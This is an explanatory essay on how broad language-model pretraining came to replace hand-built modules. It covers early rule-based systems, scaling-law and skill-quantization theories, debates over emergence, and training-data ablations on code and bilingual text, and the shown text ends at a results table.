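# Why general AI abilities come from one broad training process, and what post-training, tools and scaffolds add

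## Separate modules or one trained model: the question and the terms

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The leading models of 2026 translate between languages, write and repair software, prove theorems and plan long pieces of work. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that a single model has a rating of 3471 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The same model correctly answers 90.9% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and completes 74.2% of the software engineering tasks in Deep-SWE.

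For most of the history of AI, researchers expected each of these abilities to need its own machinery. They built systems out of modules, which are parts that engineers design and build separately, each to do one job. Many of these systems were special-purpose, meaning that they served one task or narrow field. A general model is a single network that learns from a broad mixture of data and serves many tasks. Why did general models come to do work that people had assigned to modules? And how much of these models' ability comes from the broad training rather than from what developers add afterwards?

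### Abilities built one at a time

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had numerical codes, assigned by hand, that determined which rule the program ran. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, triggered a rule that checked the next entry. Code 221 in that entry selected the first English word, and 222 selected the second. The ending *-a* had code 222, so the machine printed "angle". Another rule reversed word order, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

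Adding more rules seemed to be the way to reach general use. One newspaper reported a forecast that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. The developers remarked that the IBM 701, a general-purpose computer, had too many functions that translation did not need, and observers expected special-purpose machines to be built for translation. Later rule-based systems arranged their rules in a pipeline. One module analysed the grammar of the source sentence, the next converted that structure into one suited to the target language, and the last generated the words. These rules and modules could not be used for other tasks, such as solving a chemistry problem or playing chess.

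*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a separate program for planning, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A person wrote out the robot's world as statements in formal logic ("object B is at place b"), then added an entry for every action the robot could take. Each entry gave the conditions the action requires (its preconditions), the statements it makes false (the delete list) and the statements it makes true (the add list). For example, pushing an object from x to y requires that the object and the robot both be at x. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at y.

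In their worked example, the robot starts at a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The program compares the goal with the current state, looks for an action whose add list would reduce the difference, and takes that action's preconditions as a new goal. Pushing C away requires the robot to be at c, so the plan begins by moving the robot from a to c. The robot then pushes C to b, which also brings the robot to B, and pushes B to k.

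The search procedure in STRIPS was quite general. It would have worked as well for loading trucks if someone had written the truck-loading actions. Nilsson and Fikes called the hand-written actions operators, and expected the system's power to grow "as its store of operators grows". So in planning, as in translation, a person had to supply all the system's information about its subject, entry by entry.

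### The ideas behind the modules

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, turned this practice into a theory of mind. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s to copy structures of children's blocks. The work took years and required hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to meet. Minsky concluded that a mind must be a society of many simple, specialised "agents", each with its own way of representing things and no significant intelligence by itself.

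Minsky inferred this from engineering experience. No single method *available in 1970* could stack blocks, but that doesn't show that no single method ever could. The theory has had little direct testing because, as Singh notes, few people have tried to implement much of it. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had taken a different view in 1962, writing that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes.

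The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its best-known definition in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, including speed, a restricted subject matter and automatic operation. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module, while it works, can use only its input and its own private store of information. In the standard example, a visual illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement.

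Fodor applied this only to perception and language. He thought reasoning and forming beliefs were not modular, because they can draw on anything a person knows. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers used a looser definition of modules and extended them to reasoning and planning. But even the claim that language is modular is contested. When experimenters replaced the first sound of a word with a cough, listeners heard "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear.

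Translation runs into the same difficulty. The 1954 rules were about as encapsulated as rules can be, since each could depend only on the codes on neighbouring words. Yet according to the press reports, a machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". Choosing the right meaning of "apron" requires some knowledge of airports. A good enough translation module therefore needs knowledge from outside translation, which is one reason to suspect that a system gets both language ability and general knowledge or neither.

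Some researchers in the older tradition wanted generality from the start. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) aimed at one underlying structure for "the full range of cognitive tasks". Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support any task. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its modules as task-independent. A working memory holds the current situation, and long-term memories hold skills, facts and past episodes. A decision cycle proposes actions, ranks them and applies one.

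Soar can plan without a planning module. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches an impasse, sets up a subproblem and applies the same decision cycle to it, and this recursion produces planning. Soar can learn further rules from its own problem solving, but it has to start with some. Even for stacking blocks, Laird's example assumes one rule that proposes unstacking a block, another that rejects moves that would disturb the finished part of the tower, and a third that issues the motor command.

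Architectures of this type became less popular in AI over the following decades. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) say this was because the architectures worked only in domains that logical statements can describe and needed many rules written in advance.

### Sutton's essay

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extended that complaint to the whole field in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years the most successful methods were general ones that could take advantage of ever cheaper computation, above all search and learning. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a simpler approach using far more computation overtook theirs.

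His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He concluded that researchers should stop building the contents of minds into AI systems and build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

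The essay is short, and its evidence is a handful of cases that Sutton picked. He did not look for cases where built-in knowledge kept its advantage. More importantly for this question, people often read more into his cases than they support. The chess machine of 1997 could only play chess, and it used very little learning. Sutton's argument is about whether a system's knowledge should come from engineers or from computation. It does not settle whether one system can handle every task or each task needs its own. A thousand separately trained networks, one per task, would also have been consistent with the bitter lesson. A single network for many tasks began to look practical only with models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2019 Eric Drexler was still describing advanced AI as a collection of distinct services.

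### From raw text to a working system

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the network's numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In symbols, it reduces the sum of $-\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ over the whole text, where $w_i$ is a token and $w_{<i}$ is everything before it. The result is a base model, which continues text well but may respond to a question with more questions, because its data includes lists of questions.

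Even this stage is less uniform than its name suggests. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its models. Its paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes switching to a specialised data mix late in pretraining, which significantly improved scores on many benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides base model training into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts.

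Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good responses. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. The developers of a recent model, in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), chose this method because a program could check every problem in their training set. They therefore had no need of a second network to judge answers, whose errors could have swamped the signal. They used a variant of a common algorithm, GRPO, which in its standard form has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another.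 Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose two attempts in eight pass. Each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less so. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can only strengthen what the model already does now and then.

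Reinforcement learning also shapes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, which the developers produced by training with different length penalties. The model's training is harder to describe as one process, because after pretraining the developers trained a set of specialists, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on problems from one domain. They then combined the specialists into one network by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. This step replaced the previous version's single round of reinforcement learning on mixed problems.

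A trained model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are outside programs it can call, such as a search engine, a code runner or a proof checker. It also needs a scaffold (or harness), the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools, manages its context (the text available to the model at a given moment) and may coordinate several copies. This setup brings back some of the old modular design, outside the network. Sumers and colleagues note that much of it resembles Soar, with its working memory, long-term memory and decision cycle. In their comparison, the language model replaces the hand-written rules, having learned from text which continuation suits which situation.

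For example, a user might complain that a calendar program shows the wrong date for meetings late in the evening. The scaffold sends the model this complaint, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model writes a few lines of reasoning, which say that an evening-only error suggests a problem with time-zone conversion, and then a request to search the code for the function that computes dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes a small test with a meeting at 11 p.m. and asks to run it. The test fails, which supports the guess. The model changes two lines so that the program reads the date before it converts the time, and runs all the tests. An older test fails, so the model revises the change. All the tests then pass, and the scaffold shows the user the result.

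On the usual account, pretraining supplied the English, the programming language and the knowledge that time zones cause this sort of error. Fine-tuning trained the model to treat the complaint as a request. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to test before declaring success, the code runner showed it what the program really does, and the scaffold kept the loop going. Some of that is guesswork, because a base model is trained on many bug reports with their fixes and may have picked up the habit of testing from those.

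### Five claims

The idea that broad training has replaced separate modules bundles together several claims, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

1. One training process yields many abilities. The strong version includes transfer, a change in one ability caused by training on another, so that learning to program might improve reasoning in plain English. The usual test is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. If removing the computer code from the training data hurt programming and nothing else, and likewise for every other kind of data, the general model would be a bundle of special-purpose systems in one file.

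2. Those abilities share internal machinery. This could be false even if one training process does produce them all, because a large network has room for many separate circuits. Researchers would have to find that they can disable the parts used for translation and leave arithmetic and planning intact. Test scores bear on the claim less directly. Across many models they may show a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. But a bigger training budget could raise all scores together without any shared circuits.

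3. General models match or beat special-purpose systems. A specialist that keeps winning with similar data and computation would count against this, at least in its own field. Cost matters too, since a small translation system that is nearly as good and a hundred times cheaper has not really lost.

4. Post-training, tools and scaffolds add further ability. The alternative is that they only bring out what the base model could already do. One way to tell is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If base models given enough attempts solved everything that their post-trained versions solve, post-training would have added reliability and no new skills. For tools and scaffolds the damaging result would be simpler: take them away and the scores stay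 the same. There is some tension with the first claim here, because whatever a scaffold contributes did not come from the broad training.

5. Fewer tasks now seem to need a different kind of intelligence. People have often named a task that learning from text could never master and then seen a model master it, but a run of failed predictions does not show that the next one will fail. The finding to look for is a task on which successive general models stay stuck while more data and computation raise their other scores, and which a system built on different principles can do.

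## Theory: why predicting varied text teaches many abilities at once

In pretraining, developers do not tell the network which tasks to learn. Theories of why it still learns many start from the loss, which is the average of $-\log_2 P$ over the text, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token's loss is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits if the probability was 1/1,000.

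### What each ability is worth to a predictor

Suppose a bilingual notice at a railway station reads: "Passengers must validate their ticket before boarding. Les passagers doivent valider leur billet avant de ..." The next word is *monter*. A predictor that uses only word frequencies might give it a probability of 1 in 10,000, a loss of 13.3 bits. A predictor that also uses some French grammar can rule out everything but infinitives, which might raise the probability to 1 in 50 (5.6 bits). One that can also link *monter* to "boarding" might reach 80% (0.3 bits). The ability to translate therefore reduces the loss by about five bits.

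Other abilities help with other kinds of text. A predictor that can follow an inference can easily continue a proof that reads "The square of an odd number is odd, and p² is even, so p must be ...". If a program sets `total = 0` and then loops over a list of prices, a predictor that can work out what the loop is for can easily continue the line `total = total + ...`. If a recipe says to "separate three eggs, whisk the whites, melt the chocolate and stir in the ...", it helps to keep track of which ingredients the cook has not used yet. A model that could only translate would do no better on these three texts. Since the loss is an average over all the texts, each of these abilities lowers it, so training favors them all.

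A model could also memorise text instead of learning the ability behind it, but this often works poorly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that reads "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network with limited capacity does better to learn addition than to store the sums. Simple shortcuts are a more serious problem, since a model could complete the proof by repeating the word "even" from earlier in the sentence. Learning the real ability would lower the loss, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

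No model can eliminate the loss entirely, because people could have continued most sentences in several ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss into this irreducible part, the entropy of human text, and the excess entropy, which comes from the gap between the model's predictions and human text. Their example uses a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If the text then asks who feared violence, a human reader is sure it was the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit, all of it excess.

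This distinction helps explain why a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. Arora and Goyal use a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss changes with the size of the model and its dataset:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in natural-log units. For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.05. Multiplying both by ten gives 1.83, which is 11% lower. But if 1.61 is the entropy of the text, the loss in excess of that entropy halves, from 0.44 to 0.22.

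### Tasks that people demonstrate without meaning to

A model might have all these abilities and still be of little use if nobody could ask for a particular one. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, dealt with this problem in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. A system for one task has to learn $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system may have to translate a sentence on one occasion and summarise it on another, so it has to learn

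$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}).$$

Engineers often built the task into the network's structure, for example by giving each task its own components. Language can also specify the task. A training example can be a single string containing an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English text and then the French text. The translation objective is to predict the French text, which is the general next-token objective counted over fewer tokens. A model that predicts the whole string as well as possible therefore also translates as well as possible.

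Ordinary writing contains many strings like this. In GPT-2's training data, Radford and colleagues found a speaker who hates the word "perfume" and adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" They also found quotations in French followed by "which translates as" and an English version. A model that has learned to predict such passages can translate when a user writes the first half of one.

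GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages, translated badly. Given some English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, it scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Word-by-word substitution using an automatically built dictionary scored slightly higher. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, while the best system that had also learned without paired translations scored 33.5. However, the researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 1/500 of what earlier projects of this kind had used.

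The summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article, but they provide cleaner evidence for the argument. The researchers requested each summary by putting "TL;DR:" after the article. Without that cue, the average score fell by 6.4 points, which shows that the words in the context were selecting the task.

The argument has a gap, since no real training run reaches the shared optimum. In early experiments with a simplified setup, Radford and colleagues found that models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. In 2020, results from OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, suggested that scale could make up much of the difference. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it with "few-shot" prompts, which put a few solved examples in the context and leave the network's parameters unchanged.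 On some benchmarks it came close to systems fine-tuned for the task, and on others it remained far behind. Both models are very weak by 2026 standards.

### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

Which abilities should a model learn first, and how many? Michaud and colleagues start from three assumptions. Prediction breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law, so that the $k$-th most common one matters for a share

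$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens. Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that its average loss is $b$ while the model lacks the skill and $a$ once the model has it. A model with the $n$ most common skills then has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

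where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. When data is the constraint, the result is a little different. If the network needs some fixed number of examples $\tau$ to learn a skill, the rarest one it can learn satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$. So $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

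For a small example, let $\alpha = 1$, $b = 3$ bits and $a = 1$ bit.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 39.2% | 1.78 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

The tenth skill matters for about 0.6% of tokens. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens drops from 3 bits to 1. Someone testing that skill would see a dramatic change, but the average loss over all tokens drops by only 0.012 bits. A plot of average loss would look smooth even though each gain was abrupt.

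Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset where the assumptions hold. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each one, the network must determine whether a particular set of three bits, hidden among 100, contains an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned the frequent subtasks, and larger networks also learned rarer ones. The loss on each subtask fell suddenly, while the average loss followed a power law.

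The evidence from real language models is much rougher. The measured exponent for Pythia, a public series of models of different sizes, was 0.083. At that value, ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the loss above the floor, which leaves a very long tail of rare skills. From this exponent, the theory predicts that skill frequencies fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. To test this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by whether they would push the model's parameters in similar directions. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, which is compatible with the prediction only because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

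They call the discreteness of skills "probably our riskiest assumption". On most real tokens, loss improved at several model sizes rather than one. They can explain this by saying that most tokens depend on many skills, but a theory in which all learning is gradual would explain it too. Some evidence also counts against the simplest formulas. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on small datasets and found that a shortage of data hurt larger models more. Their law linking model size and data, also based on the skill-learning view, fitted better than the plain version.

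The idea of a common learning order has better support. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved versions of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. The models learned copying early, then changes of letter case, then grammatical changes such as "run" to "running", then translation. The rank correlation of these orders averaged 0.81 across pairs of models, even though the training data differed. That result depends on counting a task as learned when a model reaches a fixed accuracy. The agreement fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used a fraction of each model's own best score.

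### More combinations than any dataset contains

Real requests usually need several skills at once, and combinations multiply quickly. With 1,000 skills there are

$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \cdot 999 \cdot 998 \cdot 997}{24} \approx 41 \text{ billion}$$

ways to choose four. If someone cut a trillion words of text into 500-word pieces, and each piece used four skills, the pieces could cover at most 5% of the combinations. A model that handles most of them can't have learned them one by one.

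Arora and Goyal's theory aims to explain how a model could do this. They picture a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. Each piece is linked to the $k$ skills that a reader needs to understand it, and they assume these skills are drawn at random from the full set. To test whether a model understands a piece, they use multiple-choice questions like the one about the councilmen. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on pieces that use the skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on pieces that use both. They also assume that the rate of wrong answers closely tracks excess entropy.

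If a model makes mistakes on 10% of pieces, those mistakes can't all fall on the same large group of skills, because the skills are spread at random. Random graph theory therefore gives a lower bound on how many skills the model must be good at. Scaling the model up tenfold halves its excess entropy, so it makes mistakes on 5% of pieces. If the pieces are then joined at random, two at a time, at most 10% of the joined pieces contain a mistake, and each joined piece can be seen as a random draw of *pairs* of skills. The lower bound for the smaller model's single skills therefore also holds for the larger model's pairs of skills. After another tenfold increase, it holds for sets of four.

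In the paper's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. After three tenfold increases in training data, it should be good at combining most sets of eight skills. There are more than $10^{27}$ such sets, so the $10^{13}$ tokens of training data are too few to include an example of most of them.

The result explains less than it may seem to. Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law, which already implies that errors fall on *new* text, most of which contains new combinations of skills. They deliberately leave out the hard part, which is why gradient-based training generalises in this way. They show that if loss on new text keeps falling, competence at unseen combinations must follow, but only on average and only for text like the training data. Skills in real text also aren't combined at random, since few documents involve both pastry and topology, so a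 model could do well on the usual combinations and fail on a strange one.

### Does ability appear suddenly?

People may say an ability "emerges" because nobody built it separately, as with GPT-2's translation, or because it appears suddenly as models grow. The case for one broad training process over separate modules requires only the first sense. The second matters more for forecasting, because smaller models would show no sign of an ability that appears all at once.

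In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and collected examples in which performance jumped. Ryan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Steady improvement can look like a jump if, for example, a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right. If errors on the digits are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per digit gets 11% of answers right, one with 90% gets 35%, and one with 99% gets 90%.

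Arora and Goyal describe a gradual change, which they call "slow emergence". Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use a similar graph but derive a sharp threshold. They assume that a model that has seen skill A combined with B, and B combined with C, can combine A with C. As training data grows, it links more pairs of skills, and at a certain density most of the small linked groups merge into one giant group. The model can then suddenly combine almost any two skills. The sharp threshold is a possibility rather than a finding, because it depends heavily on the assumption about combining skills, which they don't test on real models.

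*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) suggests that both sides had overlooked the role of chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out that researchers usually train one model at each size, whereas they trained small networks from hundreds of random starting points. In one task, networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. Someone who trained one network per size could have seen either a smooth line or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

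The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule can't fully explain them. Networks below a minimum size, such as those with too few layers, never succeeded, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead reset part of the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in 80 random ways. They then trained each version further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all versions scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, every version did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size had no failed cluster at 10%. The clusters differed mostly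 in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this is weak evidence about whether deeper abilities appear suddenly.

### Why small models drop rare tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) began with small networks that learn a mixture of 32 numerical tasks, each of which depends on several features of the input. They proved that, in this setting, the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task times the importance of the feature within it.

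If a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, a feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data. In both tasks, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features therefore have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, including minor refinements, and learns nothing about the rare one.

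This happened even though the small networks could represent every task. The cause is that, during training, an example of the rare task moves the network's parameters in a useful direction, but the examples of common tasks that follow move them back before the next rare one arrives. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A larger network soon learns the common tasks, so they produce only weak updates and the network retains what it has learned about the rare task.

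They then trained OLMo-type language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens, and the model had to learn a hidden ordering or a form of addition among them. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also succeeded on pairs they had not seen in training. When the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but presented them in widely spaced batches, the models learned less. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with the direction the ordering task needed, while in the billion-parameter model the two were almost unrelated.

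Huang and colleagues present this as one explanation among several, and they did not test it on larger models or with much longer training. If it holds more widely, the argument from next-token prediction needs qualifying, because a small model will learn only the common abilities even though varied text rewards all of them. In that case, developers may also be able to get a rare ability more cheaply by adding examples of it than by building a larger model.

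### Shared steps or separate skills

None of this settles whether the abilities share machinery inside the network or are separate. Michaud and colleagues count skills in their derivation without considering whether one helps with another. They compare their quanta to the agents in Minsky's society of mind, so on their account a general model could be a large collection of specialised parts built by training rather than by an engineer. Arora and Goyal's proof doesn't require defining what a skill is or what happens when a model combines two.

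In Liu and colleagues' study, the order in which models learned skills suggests that some depend on others. The researchers built composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than any of its parts, though a composite could come later simply because it is harder. In the other 22, it appeared before at least one part, which is evidence against the idea that a model always builds the whole from the pieces a human would use.

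Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extended the quantization model to skills that build on each other. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. Computing $x^8$ from scratch may be hard, for example, but a network that can square numbers need only do so three times. Broad training could help in this way, by supplying the easier steps that a narrow skill needs, as Michaud and other colleagues argued in 2025.

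Whether a network reuses steps in this way seems to depend on its training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on artificial "parent" tasks and on "child" tasks whose answers can be computed from the parents' answers. When child tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the networks learned the parents first, as they would if they were reusing the parents' steps. When the same child tasks were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of them before the parents, apparently through direct shortcuts. Web text contains both common skills with rare components and rare skills with common ones, so a single language model may well share computations among some of its abilities and not others.

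## Training experiments that add or remove one kind of data

Many models trained partly on computer code also do well at tasks that have nothing to do with programming. The code may have helped, but these models differ in other ways too, and developers often don't disclose their training data. Comparing closely related models can also mislead. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) cites pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training.

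An ablation at training time is the most direct test of whether a kind of data affects a model's abilities. Researchers train two models from scratch with the same design and settings, changing only the data. If the models' scores differ by more than the usual variation between runs on identical data, the change in data caused the difference.

### The problem of the fixed budget

Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 100 billion tokens, of which 20 billion are code, 10 billion are mathematics and 70 billion are other text. If the developer removes the code and changes nothing else, the new model gets 20% less training, which will probably lower all its scores. Developers usually fill the gap by scaling up everything else in proportion. But the new model then also sees 12.5 billion tokens of mathematics, 25% more than before. If it does better at mathematics, the extra mathematics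 may be the reason. This kind of ablation measures the value of the code minus the value of whatever replaced it.

Petty and colleagues used two designs to get around this. In the "competitive" design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less ordinary text. In the "additive" design, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, with code on top. If code makes up a share $m$ of the data, the total is then

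$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m},$$

which comes to 264 billion tokens when half the data is code. Because those models also got more training, the researchers trained text-only models on the larger totals for comparison. The competitive design matches the choice that a developer with a fixed budget faces. The additive design can show whether code does any harm when the model gives up no text for it.

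The problem almost disappears when the replaced data is a small share of the total, because replacing 2% of the data increases the rest by only about 2%. The translation experiments are therefore easier to interpret than the code experiments.

### Translation and accidental bilingual text

Most of these experiments measure translation with BLEU, the overlap score from the GPT-2 tests. Its formula is

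$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human version, and $B$ is a penalty for output that is too short. If the human version is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat", the four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 54. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. BLEU doesn't count synonyms as matches, so even good translations score well below 100.

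Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched its training data for translations. They used software to find passages in two languages, then looked within them for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. Only 0.34% of passages in the training data contained such a pair, but that came to more than 30 million pairs, covering all 44 languages they checked. The pairs were good enough to train a conventional translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

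Briakou and colleagues then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. In the models trained without them, other bilingual text took their place. When translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, the smaller model's score fell from 12.5 to 5.1 and the larger model's from 24.0 to 22.2. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores fell by 5.9 and 3.0 points.

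An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text that the software classed as English still scored 17.3, but it could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The software probably missed some foreign text, and the model may also have benefited from spellings that European languages share.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed bilingual text more thoroughly in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English plus one other language (German, Spanish or French), and removed every page that contained both languages, about 2% of the total. Of these pages, 14% were parallel text, with the same content in both languages, as on a bilingual Airbnb listing. Another 72% were code-switched, meaning they moved between languages without translating, and the rest were accidental mixtures.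 The researchers also trained models with only the parallel or only the code-switched pages put back.

| Training data | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (% correct) | MLQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No bilingual pages | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Parallel pages put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Code-switched pages put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

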